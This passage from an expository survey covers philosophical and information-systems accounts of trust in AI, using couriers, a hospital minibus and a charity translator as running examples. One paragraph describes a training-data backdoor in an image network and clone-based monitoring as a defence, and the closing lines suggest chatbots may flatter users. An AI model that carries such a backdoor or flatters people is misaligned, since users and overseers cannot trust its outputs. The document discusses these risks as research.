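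This wider definition covers many more cases, but it no longer requires good reasons for trusting. It's also unclear whether G meets it, since he avoided the question of whether his bank was trustworthy. If R's bank lost her money, the arrangement would not have been advantageous, yet most people would say she had trusted the bank and it had let her down. Taddeo probably means expected advantage, because she introduces e-trust as the result of a choice the agent expects to be convenient.

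### Rival models

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf designed their model for people who build artificial agents. They borrow an idea from object-oriented programming, in which a general class passes on its features to more specific subclasses. Trust is the general class. Its eight subclasses differ in whether the trustor is human or artificial, whether the trustee is human or artificial, and whether the two communicate electronically or in each other's physical presence. A patient who trusts a robot at her bedside is in a different subclass from a shopper who trusts a program on a website. Only the shopper's trust is e-trust, because e-trust in this model requires electronic communication.

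Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf accept that an agent can use a success ratio, but they doubt that developers will always succeed in making agents rational. Programs that can modify themselves are a further problem. If Heron's software has changed since its 188 punctual deliveries, they may be weak evidence, and a customer who sees the same name may not know about the change. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf therefore want developers to be open about versions and to severely limit self-modification.

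They also disagree with Taddeo about cases where information is lacking. For them, the less a trustor knows about a trustee, the greater the risk and the more trust she needs. Using Wren, the courier without a record, would therefore take a great deal of trust on their account, but none on Taddeo's. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, since they are describing the trust someone needs to take a risk, and Taddeo is describing the trust the evidence supports.

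*A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020) explains that Buechner and Tavani treat trust as a moral matter. In their model, A has a normative expectation of B, meaning that A holds B to doing something rather than merely predicting it. People expect dough to rise in the oven, but this expectation is not normative, because it would make no sense to resent dough that stayed flat. B is responsible for doing what A expects, A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly, and A's expectation can be mistaken. A then develops a disposition to trust B. The *Revision* adds that A must also trust herself. Taddeo's rational agents, by contrast, would regard an unpunctual courier only as a bad choice.

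Buechner and Tavani's model also allows trust between strangers in what they call zones of default trust, settings where everyone knows what behavior is normal. Passengers on a subway platform, for example, trust people they have never met to leave them enough room. In their model, online financial transactions are another such zone, where people and programs can trust one another. People can also trust an institution, such as an airline, without trusting any particular employee.

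The default trust model seems closer than Taddeo's to how people behave when they use an unfamiliar cash machine. They have no record of that machine, but they know how cash machines normally work. However, default trust needs a setting whose norms people already know, and Nissenbaum had argued that many online settings did not yet have such norms. The model also requires that a program can be responsible for what it does, which is controversial.

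### When trust needs supervision

Taddeo presented the absence of supervision as a benefit of trust in 2010, but in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017) she also treats it as a danger. She keeps the wider definition and illustrates it with Bob, who believes Alice when she tells him that the grocery shop is closed and so doesn't walk there to check. Societies now trust algorithms in the same way with hiring, parole and diagnosis. Checking every run of an algorithm would take too long for anyone to use it, but people who never check may "trust and forget", and remember the technology only when something goes badly wrong.

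Her example is COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. A single success ratio for COMPAS would not have revealed this difference, because it combines the results for all defendants.

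Taddeo thinks design can help, for instance through a pop-up message telling users that an algorithm chose their search results to suit their profile. But each such measure solves only one problem, so she also calls for rules on transparency, human oversight and liability. Oversight seems to conflict with defining trust as delegation without supervision, though less so if someone other than the trustor does the supervising. For example, a judge might have good reason to use a risk score without checking it herself if a regulator routinely audited the software for errors.

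Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), argue that trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted because a trustor has to judge trustworthiness from past behaviour, which is a poor guide to a system that learns and that attackers are trying to corrupt. In one study they describe, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a neural network's training data and labelled them as speed limit signs. A network with such a backdoor behaves as expected until an image contains the sticker, so its success rate could be excellent until it fails. Testing beforehand cannot rule out a backdoor because there are too many possible inputs to try.

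The argument is strongest for systems that someone has a motive to attack. It still has some force for other systems that keep learning, because they may drift away from their record.

Taddeo and colleagues still want defenders to use AI, on the basis of what they call reliance, which they define as delegation with some control, including the power to stop the system. Psychologists usually use the term more broadly, for leaving a task to a system whether or not anyone checks it. Taddeo and colleagues recommend that suppliers develop their models and keep their training data in house, and that they train the systems against simulated attacks. Suppliers should also monitor each system constantly by comparing it with a clone running in a controlled environment, so that any divergence can raise an alert. These measures together may cost too much for ordinary commercial use, but Taddeo and colleagues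 insist on them for national security and defence.

On the 2010 scale, a defender who used more than half of the available resources on this monitoring would count as distrusting the system. The 2019 distinction between trust and reliance fits this case better, since a defender can watch a system closely without expecting it to fail. In the later chapter *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Taddeo keeps the distinction and considers what measures would let people rely on AI for cybersecurity when it is useful but trust in it is not justified.

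## Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey's systems framework

Taddeo's definition of e-trust describes a relation between one trustor and one trustee. But an AI system is usually part of something larger, such as a hospital or a road network, and people who never use it may still depend on what it does. In 2022 Lukyanenko and colleagues proposed the Foundational Trust Framework, a theory of trust that includes these surroundings. It appeared in the preface to a special issue of the journal *Electronic Markets* and consists of nine propositions, four definitions and a long list of questions for other researchers.

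### Three faults in earlier work

Lukyanenko and colleagues reviewed research on trust in AI from computer science, psychology, economics, management and several other fields. They first object that each field has mostly studied what suits its methods. Computer scientists concentrate on topics such as privacy and explainability because they can measure them mathematically. Economists favour trust games, in which one player hands money to another who may keep it. Such models can be exact, but it is unclear whether they hold for trust in general.

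They also found that many guidelines for trustworthy AI conflict. For instance, the most accurate model may be the hardest to explain, and using more personal data may improve a model but reduce privacy. They argue against leaving the AI industry to resolve these conflicts alone, comparing this to letting inmates run their own prison.

Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey's third complaint is that philosophy, psychology and sociology have offered little theory of trust. They quote a scholar from each field who was struck by how little colleagues had written about it. Those remarks date from 1986, 2000 and 2007, however, and philosophers had since published more on the subject, including Taddeo's models of e-trust. The disciplines still had no shared theory of trust in 2022.

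### Acting on incomplete knowledge

The framework takes its main idea from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a way of reducing complexity. He thought that "a complete absence of trust would prevent even getting up in the morning". Far more could happen in an ordinary day than anyone can think through, so people ignore most of the possibilities and act on the rest. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) describes this as acting as if only certain interpretations were possible, for instance by taking things at face value. Someone crossing a suspension bridge does not work out what each cable might do, and most people who pay online couldn't explain the encryption.

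In Luhmann's view, people build trust from experience and by generalising from cases they know to similar ones, so they can trust a whole social system as well as a person. This system trust depends on reliable behaviour over time and needs constant feedback. Lukyanenko and colleagues see a difficulty for AI here, because a slight change in a model's input can greatly change its output.

Luhmann's account also affects how transparent developers should try to make a model. If people trust because they cannot know everything, a model need not be fully transparent before anyone can trust it. Lukyanenko and colleagues think fully explaining a complex AI system is unrealistic anyway, and they ask what the minimum explanation is that society needs.

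Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey find Luhmann's ideas unsystematic and at times contradictory, so they combine them with the work of three systems theorists. They use Russell Ackoff's definition of a system as two or more elements that all connect with one another, directly or indirectly. From Mario Bunge, they take the idea of emergent properties, which a whole has and its parts lack. Swarming is emergent because no single insect can do it, whereas a computer's mass is just the sum of its components' masses. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the founder of systems theory, contributes the idea that open systems, which interact with their environment, can reach the same end state from different starting points and by different routes. The framework treats every system as open to some degree.

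### The nine propositions

A driverless minibus that carries people and supplies between the buildings of a hospital can illustrate the propositions.

According to Proposition 1, everything that trusts or is trusted is a system. The reasoning is that trust reduces complexity, which comes from interacting parts. Under Proposition 2, systems exist at different levels and are of different kinds. The minibus is a technical system, each passenger is a biological one and the hospital is a social one. A patient who says she trusts "the bus" may mean the vehicle, its driving software or the hospital that chose them, and her trust may be justified in one but not another.

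Four propositions then make trust depend mainly on what the trustor knows about the system:

- Its properties (Proposition 3), including those of the parts and those of the whole. The brakes may be sound and the cameras sharp, but whether the bus stops in time for a pedestrian depends on how they work together.
- The stability and predictability of its behaviour (Proposition 4). A bus that has followed one route at one speed for a year is more predictable than a bus that varies both with the traffic.
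- Its interactions with other systems (Proposition 5). If the bus obeys the hospital's traffic signals, a passenger who learns that the signals are faulty has a reason to think again about the bus.
- Its inner parts, its boundary and its mechanism (Proposition 7). The cameras and doors are at the boundary, where the bus meets its surroundings. The route-planning software is inside, where passengers cannot see it.

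Proposition 4 has two versions. In the first, trust depends on how stable the system is, and in the second, it depends on how much the trustor knows about its stability. The second is more plausible, because a fault that has had no noticeable effect cannot have changed anyone's trust.

The argument for Proposition 7 is also open to question. Lukyanenko and colleagues reason that, because an open system can reach the same end by different routes, a trustor must know its mechanism as well as its inputs to predict its behaviour. But this flexibility can sometimes make the outcome predictable without knowledge of the mechanism. If the bus always reaches the clinic, whichever road is blocked, a passenger can predict where she will end up without knowing how the route is planned. She needs to know the mechanism if she cares how the bus gets there or when it might fail.

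Proposition 6 is about trust transfer. People can transfer trust from one system to its class, from a class to one of its members, and from one class to another. They transfer more of it when the systems are more similar. A patient who has had twenty smooth rides in a driverless minibus may come to trust driverless minibuses in general, and so board one in a town she has never visited. She may extend some of this trust to driverless taxis, but probably not much to a surgical robot.

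The last two propositions concern the trustor. Under Proposition 8, trust depends on her own properties, such as her personality, and the framework also allows for her friends' influence. Under Proposition 9, her purpose determines which of the system's properties she considers. Someone taking the bus to lunch may care only about the wait, while a nurse using it to send blood to an operating theatre needs to know how often it breaks down. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) similarly presents trust as a relational process with a specific context and goal.

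### Watson on a quiz show and in a clinic

The main case in the 2022 paper is IBM's Watson, a system that answered questions in ordinary language. When it won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, hardly anyone thought about whether to trust it, according to Lukyanenko and colleagues. Trust became an issue when clinics such as MD Anderson began adopting Watson to diagnose and treat cancer. By their account, engineers had trained the software on hypothetical patients instead of real ones, and specialists found unsafe recommendations, such as a drug that could worsen a patient's severe bleeding. MD Anderson abandoned Watson after spending $62 million.

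They use the Watson case to show that trust in the same AI system depends on the larger system it belongs to, and they mention that it also illustrates the role of purpose. A wrong answer loses money on a quiz show and can kill someone in a clinic. But IBM had retrained Watson for medicine, so it was not quite the same system in both places. A doctor who was wary of it might have been responding to the higher stakes, the retraining or both. The minibus would make a cleaner test, because a hospital could run the same vehicle with the same software first for laundry and then for patients.

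Watson also shows how trust transfer can go wrong. If a hospital trusted Watson with cancer treatment because of the quiz victory, it would be relying on similarities in name, maker and technology rather than on how well the software had learned to treat real patients. Lukyanenko and colleagues accept that any two systems are alike in one or more ways, so "more similar" in Proposition 6 means little until someone specifies in what respect. The proposition may accurately describe how people transfer trust, but the transfer is justified only if the systems share the properties that matter for the task.

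### A process that sets terms

All the framework's definitions of trust describe a process that "considers the properties of another system" and controls "the extent and parameters of the interaction" with it. They differ in who trusts, what kind of process trust is and whose properties it considers.

| Term | Who trusts | Kind of process | Whose properties count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trust | A person | Mental and physiological | Another system's |
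| General trust | Any trusting agent, human or machine | Information processing and behaviour | Another system's |
| Human trust in AI | A person | Mental and physiological | Those of a specific AI system, a class of AI systems, or other systems that contain the AI or interact with it |

Finally, the framework defines human-AI systems, which consist of AI technologies, people and any other systems that interact with the technologies or may be affected by them.

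The extent of an interaction is how far the trustor opens up to the other system and how often she deals with it. Its parameters are the conditions she sets. A hospital pharmacist who trusts the minibus a little might send ordinary supplies once a day, only in daylight, and phone to confirm that each load has arrived. As her trust grows, she might add evening runs, then send expensive medicines, and eventually stop phoning. Because Lukyanenko and colleagues reject the idea that trust is simply a choice between interacting and not interacting, they can say that she trusted the minibus from the start and changed the terms as her trust grew. In Taddeo's 2010 equation, her phone calls would count as supervision and lower the level of e-trust. In the systems framework, the calls are one of the conditions she sets, and an interaction is free of conditions only when trust is full.

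The process is also a mental shortcut that directs the trustor's limited attention to whatever seems to make the interaction safe, comfortable, predictable or beneficial. Like other shortcuts, it usually works but can miss something. The pharmacist may focus so closely on whether the bus is punctual that she forgets to ask how warm it gets inside, and spoil a box of vaccines. Because the bus, the pharmacist and her information can all change, she has to keep reconsidering what she pays attention to.

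If trust is a process, a questionnaire records a person's trust at only one point in it. Lukyanenko and colleagues cite a review by Glikson and Woolley, which found that people tend to start with low trust in robots and gain more over time, while trust in virtual agents, such as programs that recommend products, tends to start high and decline. A researcher who compared the two on the first day could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who compared them a month later.

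### Questions for later research

Lukyanenko and colleagues derive most of their thirteen research opportunities from the propositions. One group is about trust transfer. Earlier studies had mostly looked at how trust in a large system affects trust in something inside it, as when legal guarantees make shoppers trust an online seller. Trust can also move from a part to the whole. "Intel inside" stickers transferred trust in a processor to the laptop that contained it, and trust in a successful AI system might similarly transfer to the organisation that adopts it. Little was known about how trust moves from one AI product to its class, or between AI and the systems it interacts with. Since then, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, have studied trust in the production and use of large language models.

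Another question is how trust works for people who are affected by AI but do not use it, such as patients, pedestrians and prison inmates. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven people who work with AI and seven who were subject to decisions that involved it. They found that trust depended more on the other people involved than on the system's features, and that different things mattered to different groups. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the finding suggests that a survey about the software alone could miss much of what trust depends on, as Proposition 5 implies.

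The questions about complexity come directly from Luhmann's idea that trust is a way of coping with complexity. If he is right, people should need trust more as AI systems become more complex. Lukyanenko and colleagues want researchers to test this, and to look for designs that use trust to make complexity manageable. They distinguish a system's actual complexity, which depends on its parts and how they interact, from its perceived complexity, which can fall with experience. A good test would have to separate the two kinds of complexity, because a regular passenger may find the minibus simple even after an update has made its software more complex.

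They also propose to measure openness by the number and intensity of a system's interactions with its surroundings, and they expect a more open system to be harder to trust. People would then trust a driverless car more in an enclosed warehouse than on a public road. They mention a driverless Toyota that hit a visually impaired athlete, after which the company's chief executive said such vehicles were "not yet realistic for normal roads". But a count of interactions may be a poor guide, because some interactions make a system safer. If the minibus receives warnings from approaching ambulances, it has more interactions but should encounter fewer unexpected events.

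Lukyanenko and colleagues consider distrust appropriate when a system is so open that nobody can predict it well. Luhmann thought that distrust, like trust, reduces complexity, because it leads people to avoid things. Their agenda therefore includes the question of when distrust of AI is healthy, which *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) takes up.

Finally, they raise the possibility that an AI system could trust or distrust people. Tielman and her co-authors ran an online experiment with 54 participants to find which cues an artificial agent could use to judge a human teammate. The general definition also covers trust between machines. *Building and Measuring Trust* (2025) reports that language models' stated trust in one another had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with implicit measures of that trust.

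### The 2025 review

*A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* (2025), by Krueger, Riedl and colleagues, took up the complaint about narrow disciplines on a much larger scale, mapping 34,459 articles on trust from three decades. René Riedl, who wrote the first draft with Frank Krueger, had contributed a paper on users' personalities to the 2022 special issue. The fifteen authors also include Roger Mayer, who co-wrote the 1995 definition of trust.

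They divided 98 research areas into eight clusters and measured the links between them. Some disciplines had worked together, especially business and economics with others, but there was little sign of academics doing research in partnership with people outside academia. In 98.7% of the articles, every author belonged to an academic or research institution.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that almost 99% of studies left out the perspectives of stakeholders such as developers, policymakers and the public. They base this on authors' affiliations, which are weak evidence because academics can study other people's perspectives without making them co-authors. Vereschak and colleagues, for example, were academic researchers, but they interviewed only AI practitioners and people subject to AI-assisted decisions. The figure is better evidence of who leads trust research than of whose views it covers.

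As a remedy, they propose the TrustNet Framework, a procedure for research projects. Researchers and stakeholders turn a social problem into a shared research question, investigate it together, and then assess the results for society and science. In NC State's *Can We Trust AI*, Mayer explains that the stakeholders should include users, people affected by AI and policymakers. The worked example is a hypothetical project on driverless vehicles, prompted by California's 2023 decision to withdraw the Cruise taxi service's permit after safety incidents.

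TrustNet organises research, whereas the 2022 framework is a theory of what trust is. Krueger and colleagues start from the 1995 definition and do not cite the 2022 paper. The two groups still ask some of the same questions, including how AI systems might judge people and one another. Krueger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether people judging an AI system's trustworthiness are judging the AI, the company behind it or both. The 2022 framework gives researchers a way to frame that question because it treats the AI and the company as separate systems and describes how trust can move between them.

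### What the framework leaves open

Most of the propositions state that trust "is a function of" something without specifying whether more of it raises or lowers trust. The minibus example shows that more knowledge could do either under each of the four propositions about knowledge.

| What the trustor learns about | A fact that could raise trust | A fact that could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Properties (3) | It brakes sharply for pedestrians | It often fails to detect wheelchairs |
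| Stability (4) | It has been on time every day for a year | It has been an hour late every day for a year |
| Interactions (5) | It receives warnings from ambulances | It takes orders from a server that hackers have broken into |
| Inner parts (7) | It has a second set of brakes | Its software learned to drive only on dry roads |

Only a finding that such knowledge made no difference would clearly count against these propositions. Stability is a good example, because a bus that is always late and a boss who always punishes bad news are both predictable.

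The same looseness appears when Lukyanenko and colleagues apply the framework to papers in the special issue. They place Riedl's review of personality under Proposition 8, and connect a study of transparency in industrial maintenance with Propositions 3 to 7. Both papers would have fitted just as well with the opposite results. The framework is therefore useful for sorting studies and noticing gaps, but less so for predicting what a new study will find. The exceptions are its claims about similarity and openness, which specify the direction of an effect. An experiment could refute them if the researchers decided beforehand what counts as similar or open.

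The definition of trust is also broad. Lukyanenko and colleagues count avoidance as a form of interaction. A patient who reads about the minibus's accidents and decides never to board it has therefore considered its properties and limited the extent of her interaction to almost nothing. Under the definition, this is human trust, although most people would call it distrust. In their discussion, they associate more trust with greater openness and fewer conditions, but the definition itself has no such scale.

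The 2022 definition also includes decisions that have little to do with trust. A man who eats at an expensive restaurant only on his birthday is limiting his visits because of one of its properties, the price, but he may trust the kitchen completely. McGrath and colleagues list five features on which established definitions tend to agree: an expectation, about a specific subject, concerning its future actions, which should turn out well for the trustor, in a situation of risk and vulnerability. The 2022 definition mentions another system but leaves out the expectation, the good outcome and the risk. Adding them would exclude the restaurant example, and probably avoidance too.

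Lukyanenko and colleagues say their definition is deliberately general. Researchers disagree about which mental states make up trust, so requiring benevolence or integrity would mean taking sides and might discourage work on other states, such as emotions. A broad definition also allows for machines that trust, and for trust in whole classes of technology. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out benevolence, but not for leaving out risk, which they say accompanies every interaction. *Beyond the algorithm* gives some independent support for looking beyond the software, criticising the main accounts of trustworthy AI for concentrating on algorithms and neglecting the rest of the system. It also objects that extending trust to artefacts reflects Western traditions, whereas the Confucian idea of *xìn* is a virtue of people. A single theory for every kind of trust would have to deal with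 that difference.

The broad definition is accompanied by the claim that trust is a prerequisite for interaction. Reliance without trust is a counterexample to this claim. If a hospital requires staff to use the minibus, they may ride it without trusting it. This case is less of a problem for the definition, because the hospital's rule, rather than a process in their minds, controls how often they ride.

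The framework also does little to resolve the conflicting guidelines that Lukyanenko and colleagues complained of. It can explain why both accuracy and transparency matter to a trustor, but not how much of one a developer should give up for the other. That depends on what is at stake, and Lukyanenko and colleagues admit that the framework represents the value of an exchange only indirectly, through the task or the trustor's beliefs. This omission matters because the stakes can change greatly, as they did when Watson moved from television to medicine.

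They also acknowledge that the framework is limited to trust in one direction, from an agent to a target. It has no terms for how two parties depend on each other, or for what one knows and the other doesn't. They suggest analysing each party in turn as a system. That may be enough for a passenger and a minibus with fixed software, but not for a system that adapts to its users, such as the port camera that learns from clerks' corrections, because each analysis would treat the other party as unchanging.

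## Trustworthiness as meeting commitments and published requirements

Lukyanenko and colleagues describe how a trustor considers a system's properties, but not which properties make the system worth trusting. Other researchers ask what a trustee must do to be trustworthy. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed that it must keep its commitments, honour its contracts or fulfil the obligations that come with its function, while governments and standards bodies have published requirements.

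To compare these proposals, suppose a charity helps recent immigrants with letters from the tax office. A volunteer pastes each letter into an AI translator and explains the result to the client, who may have to pay a fine if the translation gives the wrong deadline.

### Hawley on commitment

People rely on chairs and bus timetables without trusting them, so philosophers have looked for what trust adds to reliance. A common answer is that the trustor counts on the trustee's goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that the philosopher Katherine Hawley (1971–2021) instead thought the difference lay in the trustee's commitment, whatever the motive for keeping it. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they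 have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it.

Her example is a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work. Others may come to rely on the leftovers and feel disappointed when there are none, but the colleague never committed to feeding them, so this isn't a matter of trust. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives similar cases for distrust. Nobody distrusts a table because it can't tell the time, and a patient should not distrust a doctor for declining to prescribe opioids if the doctor had no commitment to do so. Commitments can be unspoken, as when a close friend's role in someone's life includes helping in a crisis.

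Unreliability is therefore different from untrustworthiness, as Metapsychology's review of Hawley's 2019 book *How To Be Trustworthy* also points out. If the charity's translator translates a poem badly, it is unreliable for poetry. But if nobody made a commitment that it could translate poems, the volunteers have no grounds for distrust.

Hawley argues that trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments by being careful about taking on new commitments and diligent in keeping those they have. For example, the supplier of an AI translator could leave Tigrinya off its list of languages until the translator handled it well.

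Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have commitments. The supplier seems a better candidate, since companies make promises. But Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them. On Hawley's view, a volunteer who says she trusts the supplier may only be relying on it.

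Hawley's definition also requires actual reliance. Kelsall keeps the commitment requirement but replaces reliance with the belief that if I were to rely on you to keep this commitment, you would keep it. Unlike Hawley's definition, this one covers the radiologist who trusts a tool that her new hospital has not bought.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the idea of commitment to AI models. They argue that all trust in AI is trust that a model will keep some contract, which may be explicit or implicit and holds in a particular context. In their definitions:

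- A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it.
- A person trusts a model to keep a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions.
- A person distrusts a model if she perceives it as not trustworthy to the contract and therefore does not accept that vulnerability.

For Jacovi and colleagues, the purpose of trust is to anticipate what the model will do when something could go wrong. A person who sees no risk is not trusting the model. They also limit their account to automation that people think has something like intentions, and use the term "reliance" for other automation.

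The charity might want its translator to get deadlines and amounts right, to keep no copies of clients' letters, and to work equally well in every language it offers. Each of these is a separate contract, and the translator could meet one without meeting the others. The question "Do you trust the translator?" is therefore incomplete, just as Mayer and colleagues thought "Do you trust them?" was.

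Even a contract about correctness needs careful wording. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two answers and does no better than chance. Suppose the charity uses such a model to decide whether a letter demands payment. Out of 100 letters, it is right about 45 of the 50 typed ones but only 5 of the 50 handwritten ones. A volunteer who knows this can accept its answers for typed letters and reverse them for handwritten ones, and so get 90 of the 100 right. The model is still only 50% accurate, but it is useful to her because she can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model's correctness means trusting that the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

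Jacovi and colleagues' condition about risk implies that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because no harm follows if the model is wrong. They looked at ERASER, a set of seven language tasks that researchers use to study explanations, and asked which tasks would take a person real effort and could lead to harm if the model was wrong. Only two or three met both criteria. One of these involved working out from a medical article whether a treatment had a significant effect.

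They want developers to state which contracts their models keep, so that users do not assume others. They chose the word "contract" because it implies an obligation on the developer, yet they class trust in the developer as trust between people and leave it out of their formal account. This omission makes it harder to account for trust in a contract about privacy. A volunteer can check a deadline against the original letter, but without an outside audit she has to take the supplier's word that it deletes the letters.

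### Warranted trust and a test for it

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a volunteer trusts the translator because its pages look professional. A supplier with a large budget may well produce a good interface and a good model, so her trust may turn out well. Her trust is still unwarranted, because the look of the pages does not make the translations accurate. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

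Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways in which trustworthiness can cause trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its answers, and that process has to match her prior ideas about good reasoning. A small decision tree is easy to follow, for instance, but a layperson gains no intrinsic trust from it if she has no idea how an expert would approach the task. The user doesn't need to understand everything, though. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to a patient who can be reassured when a doctor cites respected studies, even if the patient can't read them.

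Extrinsic trust comes from how the model behaves under evaluation, as a patient might trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from actual use or results on a test set (a collection of cases with known answers). The evaluation must also be trustworthy. Its cases must resemble those the user will bring, its answers must be correct, and a pass must show that the model can keep the contract in question. If the translator's supplier tested it only on newspaper articles, a score of 95% would be weak evidence of how well it translates tax letters. A test set can also target one contract. For example, the charity could give the translator 200 tax letters in each language to test whether it works equally well in all of them.

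A single measurement of trust can't show whether that trust is warranted, so Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, changing how trustworthy the model is, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted.

The charity could apply this by comparing two groups of volunteers. One group checks a sample of the output against professional translations, and the other sees only the finished pages. After a month, researchers secretly replace the translator, which translates 95% of deadlines correctly, with a version that translates 75% correctly. The figures are invented, and trust is scored from 0 to 100.

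| What the volunteers see | Trust at 95% accuracy | Trust at 75% accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample checked against professional translations | 85 | 55 | −30 |
| Only the finished pages | 85 | 83 | −2 |

The first ratings did not show the difference between the two groups. The second group was right to use the translator in the first month, but the group's trust depended little on the translator's accuracy and hardly fell when accuracy did.

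The researchers have to keep everything else the same. If the worse version is also slower, trust may fall because of the delay. The direction of the change also matters, although it isn't part of the definition. People may trust a translator more as it gets worse if leaving out difficult clauses makes its translations read more smoothly.

The test is better than the formal definition behind it. Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted if some change in the model's capability could in theory change the trust. Almost any trust meets this definition, because even someone who judges the translator by its page design would notice if it began to produce gibberish. Measuring how much trust changes after a realistic drop in accuracy avoids this problem.

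But the test does not show whether people trust the model the right amount. A volunteer whose rating fell from 50 to 20 would match the first group's 30-point change, even though she had trusted an accurate translator too little from the start. In Lee and See's terms, the test measures something closer to resolution than calibration, although Jacovi and colleagues treat "warranted" and "calibrated" as nearly the same.

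Such an experiment is also hard to run, because the charity can't give real clients bad translations. If it uses old letters instead, nobody can come to harm, so by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, which requires risk, the volunteers are not trusting anything. A bonus for every correct deadline would bring back some risk, though much less than a client faces. Jacovi and colleagues considered the methods available at the time for testing whether trust is warranted to be underdeveloped.

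### Obligations that come with a function

A contract or commitment can require too little. If the supplier promised only that its translator would produce grammatical English, it could keep that promise even if the translations gave the wrong deadlines. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, make this objection to Hawley's account with the example of a self-driving car that takes on no commitments. That car breaks no commitments, but it is less trustworthy than one that commits to driving people to City Hall and sometimes fails.

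They propose that an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its function. An artefact can have two kinds of function. Its design function is what its designer meant it to do. Its etiological function comes from its history. For example, knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut well, which benefited people and helps to explain why knives still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood for the same kind of reason, although nobody designed them.

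Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. It does everything its designer intended, so if its commitments come from its design, it is as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours. Hawley might answer that any system used for cancer diagnosis takes on further commitments with that role. Simion and Kelp reply that these commitments could not come from a design plan, because only particular systems have design plans and the general kind does not. On their own account, cancer-diagnosis systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so each one ought to recognise them, and this obligation overrides its design.

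This works for established kinds of system, but the first system of a new kind has no history. If the first cancer-diagnosis system had the same flaw, its obligations could come only from its design, and it would meet all of them despite the flaw.

Trustworthiness comes in degrees on this account. A system is maximally trustworthy to do a task if its disposition to meet its obligation to do that task is as strong as possible, and less trustworthy the further its disposition falls short of that. Calling a system "trustworthy" without qualification means it comes close enough to the maximum for the context, which determines which tasks count and how reliably the system must do them. A volunteer checking deadlines and a lawyer preparing an appeal could therefore disagree about whether the same translator is trustworthy without either being mistaken.

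Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, argues that having a function does not oblige a system to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply with the example of a satnav that nobody installs. It never guides anyone, but it breaches no obligation, because a function creates obligations only for an item that is working normally in normal conditions. This reply limits when the obligation applies but does not really explain why "it ought to work like this" should express an obligation rather than a standard of good working order.

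Choi also objects that someone who does more than their duty is more trustworthy than someone who does only their duty, although both meet their obligations. Kelp and Simion compare two nurseries with the same record, one of which gives the children a sticker every week. Parents may prefer the one with stickers, but it is no more trustworthy. If one nursery instead serves healthier food, it may be more trustworthy, but Kelp and Simion say that nurseries are already obliged to feed children well.

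Carter (2023) raises a harder case in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, and may fulfil it by recommending conspiracy theories. If every function counts towards trustworthiness, the system could be maximally trustworthy. If only the function of representing things accurately counts, the system is not trustworthy, but neither is AlphaCode, which DeepMind trained to write useful code.

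Kelp and Simion accept that every function counts towards trustworthiness. They reply that YouTube's recommendation system may be perfectly trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but it is not trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theorising, which is not part of its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who can be relied on to carry out a killing. They see the moral objection to the system as a reason to use it cautiously, change it or avoid it, but think it has no bearing on the system's trustworthiness.

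The reply is consistent, but a viewer who asks whether the system is trustworthy usually wants to know whether its recommendations will serve her, and the system's function may be to serve someone else. The account is useful when the system's function matches the trustor's purpose, as it mostly does for a knife or a cancer test.

### The function of a general-purpose model

The charity's volunteers might use a chatbot instead of a dedicated translator. People use the same chatbot to write code and plan holidays, so its function is hard to name. Carter, writing in 2023, says that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT for conversational fluency, and that it favoured fluency over accuracy when the two conflicted. If fluency is the chatbot's function, a fluent translation that gives the wrong deadline breaches no obligation.

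Simion and Kelp's theory allows a different answer, because a product's etiological function depends on why the product survives, which may differ from what its developers optimised for. People keep using chatbots partly because the answers help them, and many kinds of help require accurate answers, so accuracy may have become part of a chatbot's function. But flattery may also have become part of it, if people return partly because chatbots flatter them.

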